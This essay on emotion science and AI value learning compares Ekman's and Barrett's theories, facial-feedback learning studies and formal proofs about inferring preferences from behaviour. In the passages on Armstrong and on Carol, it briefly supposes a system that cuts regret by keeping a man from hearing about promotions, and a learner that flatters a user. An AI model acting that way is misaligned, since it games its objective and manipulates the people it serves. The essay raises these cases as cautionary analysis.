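In 2005 a program for recognising emotions rated the *Mona Lisa* 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The scores add up to 100% because the program divided its answer among emotions that its makers had chosen. It could not report any other state, such as tiredness.

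Barrett and her colleagues think much of the machine-learning evidence has this flaw. In a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they examined studies by basic emotion theorists and by constructionists. They found that both groups' models reproduced the assumptions and examples the researchers had put into them, and so could not settle the dispute. They recommend testing the same varied data under several theories, and including voices, words and the situation.

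The problem is so common for a historical reason. *Labels and Emotions Machine Learning's Scientific Objects* argues that machine learning and the psychology of expression suited each other because both relied on pictures of faces labeled with emotion words. A classifier needs such a collection to learn from, and the label "angry" then comes to mean whatever the raters agreed to call angry.

In the video study, the face network could recognise only 16 expressions, and it labelled them as English speakers in India would. If a Trobriand boy had threatened his brother with a gasp, the network would have had to label the gasp as surprise, awe or something else on its list, and it would have given a gasp in Spain the same label. A study like this can therefore show that a set of expressions picked out by one group of people occurs in similar settings around the world, but not that people around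 the world would pick out the same set.

Cowen and his colleagues can best reply that the labels don't explain the rest of their result. Using "awe" as a label doesn't explain why awed faces appear in firework videos in 12 regions. In the second experiment, the network that labelled the contexts used only text, so the images could not have influenced both sets of labels. If the 16 labels were meaningless, the regions should not have agreed. Cowen and Keltner also maintain that the data support about 20 or more kinds of emotion, more than either traditional theory would have led them to include.

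The reply shows that the network detects something real in faces, but it does not establish that this is emotion. A program that looked only for wide-open mouths would find them at concerts in every region, because people sing there. That consistency would not show that an open mouth expresses a universal emotion.

Researchers could look for shared expressions without starting from emotion labels. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) used measurements of the brain and body, and people's reports of their feelings, to compare classifiers trained on emotion labels with programs that grouped the data without them. The groups found without labels often differed from the labelled emotions. This doesn't prove that the emotions aren't there, because such a program may group recordings by whatever varies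 most, such as how much people moved. But researchers could use the same method on facial movements, separately for each society, then check whether the groups match. They could also have raters in each region label the faces in their own language, with no list to choose from, and train a network on each set of labels. If the networks from the Trobriand Islands and Spain sorted the faces into the same groups and differed only in the names they used, that would support Ekman's view much better than the evidence he collected among the Fore.

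## What each theory says about where values come from

A system that learns what people value has to start with assumptions about what those values might be. If all humans inherit the same emotions, it could begin by assuming that they share certain concerns, such as staying close to their children. If people make emotions from learned concepts, it may have to learn much more about each person by observing them.

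### Sarma and Hay's mammalian values

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, argue that AI systems that infer human values by watching people should start from inherited emotions. They favor inferring values because a programmer who tried to write them down would probably leave something out. In their example, a household robot correctly infers that the family dog is nutritious but doesn't account for what the dog means to the family.

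Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural history. The mammalian part consists of Panksepp's seven emotional systems. They include it because humans form attachments, grieve, play and defend territory much as other mammals do, and use similar brain structures to do it. In their account, thinking and history turned these shared motives into the more complicated things people now call values.

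Sarma and Hay suspect that many conflicts between people are shallower than they look. Suppose one friend wants to eat Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both. An AI system that understood the motives behind people's demands might find more solutions like this. But the example assumes that the friends' underlying wishes are compatible. Two people who both want the last seat on a plane may understand each other perfectly and still be in conflict.

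Their main practical argument is that a learner with better starting assumptions needs fewer examples, and so has fewer chances to do harm while it is still learning. Suppose a girl cries when her father leaves the room, and a learner is considering 1,000 equally likely explanations. One is that she wants him near, and each observation is twice as likely under that explanation as under any other. The learner needs ten observations before that explanation is about as likely as all the others together, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it had known that young mammals cry when separated from a caretaker, and so had started by giving that explanation one chance in eight, it would have needed only three. But a mistaken starting assumption can slow learning. A learner that gave the correct explanation one chance in a million would need 20 observations.

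Sarma and Hay imagine giving an AI system a mammalian core and then having it study all of the world's digitised books and films, so that its model of human values gradually becomes more detailed. They also suggest that, once the technology allows it, researchers could run a test by inferring goals separately from videos of humans and of other mammals and seeing how much the two sets have in common.

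### What they leave open

Sarma and Hay acknowledge leaving out the details of the learning method, much of the neuroscience, and the disputes between rival theories. They also give no probabilities. A learner would need to know how likely a person with a CARE system is to prefer one thing over another, and a list of seven systems doesn't provide that.

Sarma and Hay are also unclear about the role of the mammalian values, which are sometimes the learner's first guess about what humans want and sometimes the AI system's own motives, "merged with AI cognition". The difference matters because an assistant could be very useful if it expects people to be angry when someone thwarts them, but not if it is itself driven by RAGE. In the second version, they also allow that some values from human history might never develop in the AI system, or might no longer be needed. People whose values depend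 on that history would probably object.

In a follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) proposed that researchers identify "linchpin" findings, which support a large body of other work, and repeat those studies before building on them. They listed the dispute over whether emotions are innate or constructed as a good place to start, and cited Barrett's criticism that much of the older evidence rests on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods. For disagreements that no single experiment could settle, they suggested workshops and structured rounds of expert discussion.

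*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) offers a second version of the decomposition. The first part is the rewards all mammals share, perhaps including curiosity and the pleasure of learning skills. The second is rewards that humans have elaborated in their own way, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts. The third is what people have concluded by thinking about their values, which they pass on through culture. This version improves on the first because it allows for inherited motives that rats don't have. But the paper calls it one possible decomposition, and doesn't explain how to decide whether gift giving belongs in the second part or the third.

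### How innate drives could produce ideals

*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (Byrnes, last revised January 2026) gives a more detailed account of how inherited motives become learned values, building on Byrnes's division between innate behaviours and learned concepts. He calls the cortex and other areas that learn, over 90% of the brain, the Learning Subsystem. It produces nothing useful at first and improves with experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem form the Steering Subsystem, which sends the rewards that the Learning Subsystem learns from. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a person's might reward high status, so similar learning processes would lead to very different aims.

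Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this arrangement as a learner and a teacher in one brain. The teacher can't reward survival or having children, because those outcomes come too late to guide a young animal. It has to reward things that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, such as sweet food.

The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt or popularity. A man who wants to pay off his credit card has learned what debt is, and perhaps that it leads to sleepless nights and his parents' disapproval. Byrnes would say that the man's goal comes from this knowledge and from innate drives that make worry and disapproval unpleasant. Byrnes's view doesn't depend on any particular list of emotions, such as Ekman's, because he doesn't expect innate circuits to match emotion words.

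In *Valence series 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes proposes that the brain gives every thought a score. If the thought of walking to a café for a sandwich scores well, the person will probably go. Experience attaches scores to concepts too, and a thought's score is roughly a weighted average of the scores of the concepts in it. Someone who likes the moon will tend to like plans that involve the moon. The score also depends on what the person is paying attention to. A man may be keen to go to the gym when he thinks of his New Year's resolution, but reluctant when he thinks of how cold and smelly it is.

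Byrnes thinks ideals develop in the same way. In *Social drives 1*, he suggests one innate circuit underlies compassion, spite, and much of people's pursuit of status and obedience to norms. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, he imagines that Carol admires Doris. If Doris values honesty, being honest makes Carol feel that Doris will approve of her, so honesty becomes rewarding. The same drive could have taught Carol to value loyalty or baggy jeans. Byrnes calls much of this speculation, and says nobody has found the neurons that he thinks register other people as friends or enemies.

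If he is right, everyone's values develop from similar drives, but a learner can't predict a person's values from those drives alone. The woman whose opening paragraph the assistant rewrote may care about writing in her own voice because a teacher she admired once praised it. With a different teacher, she might have learned to value brevity and welcomed the assistant's edit.

### If emotions are learned, are values learned too?

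Barrett's theory is about emotions, but it suggests an argument about values. People organise much of their lives around emotions they hope to feel or avoid, such as pride and embarrassment. If they make those emotions using learned concepts, what they care about depends partly on which concepts they have learned. It may also vary with the situation and change when they learn new concepts.

Some Swedes began to feel *flygskam*, shame about flying, when they learned how air travel affects the climate. A constructionist can say that they learned to make a new kind of shame, and that some of them then took the train to avoid it. Someone who believes in innate emotions can reply that they felt the same shame as before, for a new reason. Both would agree that a traveller's attitude to flying depends on what the traveller has learned. They would disagree about whether knowing how people feel shame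 about lying or stealing helps a learner predict how they will behave when they are ashamed of flying.

Smart and colleagues propose treating human values as a category of highly variable instances tied to particular cultural circumstances, as Barrett's theory of constructed emotion does with anger or fear. Honesty, for example, might require a surgeon to tell a patient about a mistake but allow the same surgeon to praise a friend's bad singing. Smart and colleagues contrast this view with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people in all cultures share a fixed set of basic values, which change little in adulthood.

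Of the alignment papers reviewed, 91% did not specify whose values they meant, and 53% treated values as unchanging. The second figure is less reliable because annotators agreed only about half the time on whether a paper did this. The comparison with emotions is also only an analogy, so evidence that anger varies from one episode to the next does not show that honesty does. To show that, researchers would have to study how people apply the idea of honesty in different places and situations.

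### Preferences made while choosing

There is more direct evidence that people construct preferences. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

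Later the students saw each bet separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it. Many had chosen the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their choices and prices implied opposite preferences. Of 173 students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this pattern. They thought that when people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the risk of losing, but that the chance of winning matters more when people choose between bets. On this explanation, the students worked out their answers when asked instead of consulting a ranking they already had, and the question affected how they did it.

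The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students had been careless, and repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money at stake. The reversals remained. But the bets in each pair were worth almost the same on average, and the students had no experience with them. A father asked to choose between his daughter's safety and $16 will give the same answer however the question is phrased. The experiment shows that people construct some preferences, but not how many.

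Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from a person's values and reasons. They model decisions in three stages: Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide. A woman choosing between two flats, for example, first evaluates each flat separately for beauty, safety and distance from her mother. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, as far as she can, and acts on the result. If she can't say how much beauty is worth an extra hour's drive to her mother, the second stage may leave the flats unranked.

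The values in the first stage are what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe something and judge it. "Helpful" is one, because deciding whether an action was helpful requires working out what someone was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. "Preferable" is a thin concept, because it means only that one thing is better than another. A system that has learned only that a woman prefers one flat to another can't predict what she would think of a third, but it can make a reasonable guess if it has learned that she wants to live near her mother. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may not provide enough information to learn thick concepts.

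Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that people don't have to go through all three stages each time, since they can store the result and act from habit. Even a constructed preference may therefore be very stable years later.

### Constructed preferences without constructed emotions

Constructed preference and constructed emotion are separate claims, so these experiments don't by themselves support Barrett. Byrnes's man at the gym shows how preferences could be constructed even if emotions are not. His drives are innate, and his fear and disgust might be too, yet whether he wants to go depends on how he thinks about the trip. The students could likewise have reversed their preferences even if every emotion on Ekman's list is innate.

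Emotions could also be constructed while many preferences stay fixed. A man might feel miserable in the cold when lost on a mountain and excited by it when jumping into a lake with friends. He might still prefer a warm bedroom to a cold one all his life, because his body needs to keep its temperature within a narrow range.

Findings about preference reversals therefore can't settle the dispute about fear, and discovering that fear has its own circuit wouldn't show that people already have rankings of bets, flats or opening paragraphs before they are asked to choose.

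### Drives that people reject

People may have innate drives they would rather not have. A woman fasting for religious reasons is hungry, and hunger is as innate as any motive. An assistant that correctly detects her hunger and orders her lunch acts against something she values. The same problem applies to Panksepp's systems. Mammals inherit RAGE as much as CARE, but most people who lose their temper with their children wish they hadn't. Sarma and Hay don't explain how a learner should tell which inherited motives to serve and which to help people restrain.

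Byrnes answers that the wish to restrain a drive comes from drives too. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that this is true even of the desires people are proudest of, such as the desire for justice. One of his arguments uses MuZero, a program that learns to play games from rewards. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would make random moves forever and never start pursuing justice. He also cites findings that some groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus organise parenting and sociability, and others organise aggression. His third argument comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that facts about how the world is can't by themselves establish how it ought to be. The cortex learns to predict facts, so Byrnes thinks something else must supply the "ought".

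These arguments make it plausible that nobody would value anything without some innate motive, but they don't show that the motive determines what a person values. Carol's wish for approval helps explain why she became honest, but she may stay honest even when Doris would never find out if she lied, and may feel that her honesty has nothing to do with approval. A learner that served her original wish for approval would flatter her, even though she now values honesty.

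Byrnes's theory allows for this distinction because people's thoughts about their own desires also get scores. The fasting woman wants food, but she likes the thought of being someone who keeps the fast. Byrnes connects what people call their values with these thoughts about desires. A learner would then need evidence of how people regard their own wants, which it can't get from the wants alone.

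### Wanting without liking

People can also want things they don't enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge showed that wanting and enjoying can occur separately in rats, which lick their lips when they taste something sweet, much as human babies do. He and his colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them. But when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. They still seemed to like sugar, although they no longer did anything to get it.

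Evidence that wanting can separate from pleasure complicates any attempt to read values from the brain's reward systems. Panksepp thought that rewards work only by changing how an animal feels, but in some rats, apparent pleasure no longer led to eating. In *On Valence*, Carruthers describes a growing view that humans and other animals use valence as a common scale for comparing options when they decide intuitively. He argues that valence represents how good or bad things are for the animal. If wanting can separate from pleasure, a learner that watches a person's choices could reach different conclusions from one that watches for signs of pleasure. For example, a smoker may crave every cigarette but enjoy few of them and wish she had never started.

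In *Valence series 1. Introduction*, Byrnes says that the score he calls valence is closer to wanting than to liking, so his theory is better suited to predicting what the smoker will do than to finding out what she enjoys.

Defenders of innate drives can reply that wanting and liking usually go together in a healthy brain. Berridge's later work also gives them some support. In 2013 he and Mike Robinson taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new state. Someone who knew only their past behaviour would have expected them to back away, but someone who also knew that mammals have an innate appetite for salt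 could have predicted the change.

### What would a constructionist learner generalise from?

People predict strangers fairly well, so something must limit how much people's values differ. If people made their values only from their own experience, what a learner discovered about its first 1,000 users would not help it predict the next one.

Constructionists can point first to the body's needs, which are central to Barrett's theory and much the same in everyone. A learner can therefore assume that a stranger wants food, sleep and warmth, but these needs are much less help in working out what she wants from an editor.

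They can also appeal to culture. People who grew up with the same language and customs have learned many of the same concepts, so a learner could generalise within a group and make weaker assumptions about outsiders. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a human capacity that would make this easier, which is to detect the rules other people follow, obey them and punish those who break them. All humans could share this capacity even though the rules differ, so a learner in an unfamiliar town could expect rules about queuing or greeting without knowing what they are. But groups overlap and their members disagree, so the woman at her desk may share a language and an office with someone who is delighted when an assistant rewrites his first paragraph.

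The way people construct preferences may also be more regular than the preferences themselves. Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict which way the students' preferences would reverse because many people respond to the two questions in the same way. A learner that accounted for this would treat a price and a choice as different kinds of evidence, and wouldn't conclude from the conflict that a student had no preferences. Researchers know much less about how people form something like the wish to write in one's own voice, which may take years and which no experimenter has observed from the beginning.

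## Inferring preferences from faces, voices and actions

A man doesn't apply for a promotion before the deadline. He may not want the job, or he may want it badly but have put off the form until it was too late. Both explanations predict what he did, so an observer can't choose between them from his behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, records how good each action would be for the person in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills, biases and bad habits. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

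p(R) = π

The observer sees the policy π and wants to know the reward function R. But any R fits any π, because we can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. The man's failure to apply is therefore compatible with his wanting the promotion, dreading it or wanting something unrelated. Watching him for longer doesn't help, because this holds even if the observer knows what the man would do in every situation. A system can't guarantee a safe choice either, because whatever it does on his behalf, he might have a reward function for which its plan is at least half as bad as the worst possible plan.

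Scientists often deal with ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found three useless explanations among the simplest. In the first, the man wants nothing; in the second, he always wants to do exactly what he is doing; in the third, he always wants to avoid what he is doing and always fails. Each program needs only a few more lines than a description of his behaviour. A correct explanation must also generate all of his behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter.

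It is probably longer, because it has to describe his biases in detail. In one well-known experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it, and their proofs about simplicity exclude odd programming languages in which the correct explanation is very short. But the problem would remain even if they were wrong about the length of the correct explanation, because every sensible explanation of the man has an alternative, about equally simple, in which he wants the opposite of everything and his planner acts against what he wants.

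Most methods for learning rewards from behaviour assume, rather than learn, how people turn preferences into choices. They usually assume that people tend to choose the better option but make random mistakes. This works when the mistakes are random. But if a man wants a job and puts off the application form every year, such a method will infer that he doesn't want it.

People still judge each other's wishes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. The linking assumption, which connects an emotion with what a person wants, is one of these.

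### Regret and relief

Most people would infer that the man wanted the promotion if he groaned when the deadline passed, and that he didn't if he breathed out and smiled.

However, the proof still applies when we count his groan as evidence. Groaning is an action, so it is part of his policy, and it also fits the explanation in which he wants the opposite of everything. In that explanation, he groans because things have gone his way. We reject that explanation because we assume that people regret losing what they wanted.

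In a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong shows what this assumption adds. Someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. She didn't choose the gift, so her only behaviour is what she says, and she might say it for its own sake. Her behaviour alone therefore doesn't show which gift she prefers. If we also assume that stated regret is accurate, it follows that she prefers the sword.

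It still doesn't follow that she is rational. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that she tells the truth. To rule this out, Armstrong also lets her act. If she repeatedly tries to get the sword and then says she is glad to have it, the simplest remaining explanation is that she wants it and knows how to pursue it. Simplicity can again help choose between explanations once an assumption about emotion has excluded the backwards ones.

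However, people often don't report regret accurately. If the phone came from a beloved but formal aunt who is present, the woman will probably say she is delighted. An observer who adds exceptions for formal relatives, job interviews and sarcasm makes the assumption complicated, and again can't easily tell a complicated bias from a real wish. Armstrong suggests asking people which of their own expressions of regret are genuine. He also warns that a system guided by this assumption alone might simply minimise regret, perhaps most easily by stopping the man from hearing about promotions.

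A second post, also titled *Normative assumptions*, separates regret about an outcome from regret about a decision. "I wish I'd got it" is evidence of what the man wanted. "I knew I should have filled in the form" is also evidence about his planner, because he is saying that he acted against his own judgement. He could groan the same way with either remark, so the groan alone wouldn't show an observer which kind of regret he felt.

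Relief is similarly ambiguous. A man who smiles when the deadline passes may be glad to keep his present job or glad to have escaped the interview. In the second case, he might be delighted to get the promotion without an interview.

In the second post, Armstrong proposes choosing the emotions and personal stories that matter most, training an AI system to recognise them, and only then letting it learn from what people say about their values. If Ekman is right, there is already a short list of evolved emotions to use. But if Barrett is right, the list will reflect the concepts of whoever writes it, and the system will apply those concepts to people who have different ones.

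### Faces as feedback

Engineers have usually started by asking whether facial expressions can replace a button that means "good" or "bad", a narrower problem than finding out what someone values.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, studied facial feedback at a science museum in Amsterdam using TAMER, a method in which a program learns a task from a person's approval and disapproval. There, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each spent up to 15 minutes training a program to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*, pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The researchers kept the data from 498 visitors, and had told 254 of them that the program would also learn from their happy and sad faces. The program actually learned only from the keys, while a camera recorded everyone.

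The team then trained a neural network to predict which key a person had pressed from two seconds of video around each keypress. Guessing would be right about half the time. The network was right 66% of the time for people who had been using only the keys, and 70% for those who thought their faces counted. Accuracy was higher with competition. It was 73% when people could see how the programs of their friends and relatives were doing, and 78% when they also thought their faces counted. People in these groups moved their faces more, which gave the network more information.

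Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions with each keypress replaced by the network's prediction; nobody trained a program live with their face. In three of the four groups, the program did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the group with the most expressive faces, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from the recorded keypresses. The replay was also easier than live training would be, because the recordings showed when the person had given feedback and the network had to predict only whether it was good or bad.

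The program's game scores rose at first and then fell, because many trainers got bored with making Mario run to the right and began teaching him other things, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. For learning values, this matters more than the study's accuracy figures, because the program may have been learning what its trainer wanted even as its score fell.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, wanted reactions that people did not intend as feedback to the program. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the observers in proportion to its score so that they would want it to do well. They told the observers that their reactions were being recorded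 for research, but did not ask them to teach the program.

Before training a network, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the observers' faces alongside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three kinds of event from best to worst. Their scores were measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 on average for guessing, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. Five of the six did better than guessing, but only one did so by a clear margin, averaging 0.57, and the average for all six was 0.21. Since people who study this for a living did so poorly with strangers' faces, we shouldn't expect the task to be easy for a program.

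The network learned to predict the taxi's gains and losses directly from facial and head movements, without first classifying an emotion. It ranked the events better than chance on recordings it was not trained on. Ten new people then watched a taxi that adjusted its driving to their reactions as it went, and in nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi driving at random would have.

In the last test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put cans in a recycling bin and leave other objects alone. The network had learned only from reactions to the taxi. When the researchers averaged its scores across observers, its ranking of eight robot performances agreed fairly well with the correct one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). So people's faces reacted in some of the same ways when the taxi lost money and when the robot binned the wrong object. But the network had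 already learned from these people's faces, and the average doesn't show how much it misread each of them.

Neither study depends on Ekman's list. Li and colleagues needed only a link between faces and approval that held across people, since they tested the network on people who were not in its training videos. Russell's claim that people everywhere can see whether someone feels good or bad would be enough to support that link. Cui and colleagues assumed even less about emotion. They warn that a smile can mean frustration, and they expected a network trained on one person to do better for that person. A constructionist could accept nearly all of this, but would not expect one network to work for everybody in every setting.

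Cui and colleagues' payment scheme was a clever way to solve the hard problem of knowing what the observers wanted, but it did so by supplying the preference in advance. The observers sat alone in a quiet room with nothing else to react to and one obvious thing to want. By contrast, the woman whose opening paragraph the assistant rewrote has a deadline, a headache and several things she might want, none of which she has been paid to want.

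### What has changed since 2020

Recent work has made systems better at naming what a face seems to show. Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues built *EMONET-FACE* (2025), a test with 40 categories, including bitterness, teasing, fatigue and intoxication. They based it partly on Barrett's theory and do not claim that the categories are biologically universal. Image generators produced the faces, and a general-purpose model labelled more than 200,000 of them for training. Psychology experts rated another 2,500 faces on all 40 categories.

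The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they averaged 0.19. They agreed most on elation (0.58), amusement (0.56) and anger (0.46). For concentration they scored −0.02, so they could not reliably tell when a face showed it, and concentration is one of the main reasons people scowl when they aren't angry. Schuhmann and colleagues report that their own models do as well as the experts. That is less impressive given how little the experts agree. The people pictured also don't exist, so no one can check an answer by asking them.

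The test also applies only part of Barrett's theory. It uses her theory to justify a longer, more cautious list of labels, but it presents faces without the situation, history or body that, in her view, give a face most of its meaning. She would expect experts to disagree under those conditions.

EMONET-FACE covers emotion recognition but not what the person wants. Some work on learning preferences has moved away from faces. UPSHIFT, the 2026 method that adapts an assistant to its user, relies on requests for revision. These are less ambiguous than a frown because each one refers to a particular reply.

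### From an emotion back to a desire

Psychologists have studied how people use someone's emotions to work out what that person wants. In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018), participants saw how characters reacted to events that the characters had or hadn't wanted, expected or caused. In every version of the experiment, participants could work out what a character wanted. When the character had only watched the event, whether they could work out what she had believed beforehand depended on whether they saw one reaction or two.

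Suppose a girl's face falls when her grandfather opens a box and takes out a scarf. She evidently didn't want a scarf, but we can't tell whether she expected one. If she was beaming while he untied the ribbon, she probably thought the box held something better.

The computer scientist Celso de Melo and his colleagues call this kind of reasoning "reverse appraisal", and the review *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* expresses it as a formula:

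P(beliefs, desires | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | beliefs, desires, outcome) × P(beliefs, desires)

The linking assumption in the formula's middle term comes here from appraisal theory. Under this formula, an observer has to infer beliefs and desires together, because the girl could be disappointed after wanting a toy and expecting one, or after wanting one very much with little hope of getting it.

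*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) works this out in much greater detail for the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players, here called Arthur and Bella, secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants chose to split about half the time, although a player who cared only about money would always steal.

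The model assumes that Arthur cares about three things, in proportions that an observer doesn't know: money (weight M), not coming out ahead of Bella (A), and not ending up behind her (B). A simplified version shows how one choice can reveal something about all three. Suppose the pot is $100 and Arthur thinks Bella is equally likely to split or steal. Then

value of splitting = ½ × 50M − ½ × 100B = 25M − 50B

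value of stealing = ½ × 100M − ½ × 100A = 50M − 50A

Splitting is better for Arthur only if A is greater than B + ½M. So an observer who sees him split can infer that he probably minds taking advantage of Bella, and probably cares less about money and about being the loser than a player who steals does. Observers in the study drew these conclusions. The full model also allows for random choices, for a dollar mattering less when the pot is large, and for Arthur's concern about what the audience will think of him.

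The model then estimates how Arthur would judge the result. It compares what he got with what he wanted, with what he expected, and with what would have happened if he or Bella had chosen differently. Finally, it learns from observers' answers how these comparisons relate to 20 emotions. The model needed an estimate of why the player acted as he did to predict guilt well, and it needed the player's concerns about other people to predict embarrassment and envy.

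All of this describes what observers think players feel. Participants read invented scenarios and said what a player would feel, and Houlihan and colleagues state that they did not test whether these predictions were accurate. If everyone wrongly believed that players who steal on game shows feel guilty, a perfect model of observers would also predict guilt.

The model still suggests how emotions could reveal preferences that choices on the show can't. If two players both steal, but one then looks guilty and the other only embarrassed, an observer who trusts the model's assumptions will conclude that the first minds leaving Bella with nothing, while the second minds being seen to do it. The first might split in an anonymous game, and the second probably wouldn't.

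### A cup of coffee

Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, used logic instead of probabilities. In their definition, a person feels joy about an action if she believes that something is now true that was not true before the action, and she values that thing. A robot that knows she feels joy about an action, and knows what changed, can then infer what she values. By "value" they mean something close to a goal or desire, so having ice cream can count as a value. Their definition of joy comes from a version of appraisal theory that the psychologist Andrew Ortony and two colleagues developed.

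Often the robot won't know which change matters. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a user drops a cup of coffee and looks distressed. She may care about the cup or the coffee. They call this an incomplete emotion, and treat it as a statement that she cares about at least one of the two. If she later drops an empty cup and doesn't seem to mind, the robot can rule out the cup and conclude that she cares about the coffee.

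The method treats this reasoning as a debate. The user's distress supports an argument for each possible value. Her later calm supports an argument against one of them, and the robot keeps the arguments that survive. New observations can overturn old conclusions, which is useful because the user might care more about a particular cup, such as her late mother's favourite.

The proposal handles calm less well. If people scowl in only about a third of their angry episodes, an angry person usually shows a calm face, and a robot that treats that face as proof that she doesn't care will often be wrong. The proposal also allows only one value behind each emotion, but a user may be sorry about both the cup and the coffee. Luo and colleagues presented it as a short outline and reported no experiment, so we don't know how well it would work with people.

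### How much is a scowl worth?

The assistant that rewrote the woman's opening paragraph needs to know how far her scowl should change its mind. Suppose that people who are having their work edited are angry 10% of the time. In the Western studies that Barrett cites, people scowl in 35% of their angry episodes. Suppose they also scowl in 10% of other states, such as concentration or confusion. That last figure, like the first, is made up for illustration. Then

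P(anger | scowl) = (0.35 × 0.10) / (0.35 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.035 / 0.125 = 28%

The scowl nearly triples the probability that she is angry, but she probably isn't. In this example, people who aren't angry outnumber angry people nine to one, so they produce most of the scowls.

If the assistant has just overwritten a paragraph that she had asked it to leave alone, anger might be 50% likely before it looks at her face. The same scowl then gives

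P(anger | scowl) = (0.35 × 0.50) / (0.35 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.175 / 0.225 = 78%

The table adds two other cases.

| What the assistant sees | If anger was 10% likely beforehand | If anger was 50% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A scowl | 28% | 78% |
| No scowl | 7% | 42% |
| A scowl from someone who scowls in 30% of her other states | 11% | 54% |

Here the situation is better evidence of anger than the face. Anger is 42% likely after an infuriating edit even without a scowl, but only 28% likely after an ordinary edit with one. If a person scowls whenever she reads closely, her scowl is almost no evidence that she is angry.

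If she also sighs sharply, and a sharp sigh is three times as likely in anger as in other states, the probability that she is angry rises from 28% to 54%. This assumes that the sigh and the scowl are independent, which they wouldn't be if people who try to hide their anger hide it in both face and voice.

The calculation also assumes that the 35% for anger is the same whether the angry person is alone at her desk or facing her manager. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* sets out a formula for combining a face with a situation, which makes the same assumption and gives the same 78%. Neither constructionists nor basic emotion theorists, who allow for display rules, would expect the percentage to stay fixed. The study also found that people combine faces and situations only to a limited extent, and differently from one person to the next. The formula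 is therefore better as advice on how to combine them than as a description of how people do it.

### Angry about what?

Suppose the assistant is now 78% sure that the woman is angry. She might be angry about the wording of the new paragraph, about being overruled, or about having to finish the report at all. If these are equally likely and she is angry about only one of them, the probability that she is angry about being overruled is a third of 78%, or 26%. A perfect anger detector would raise this only to 33%.

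*Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) points out that many computer models can't express the difference. They store an emotion as one number or a short list of numbers, such as anger at 6 out of 7. But people are angry at someone or about something, and an observer needs to know who or what that is to predict what they will do next. Ong and colleagues suggest writing theories of emotion as small computer programs, which can represent an emotion's object, cause and history.

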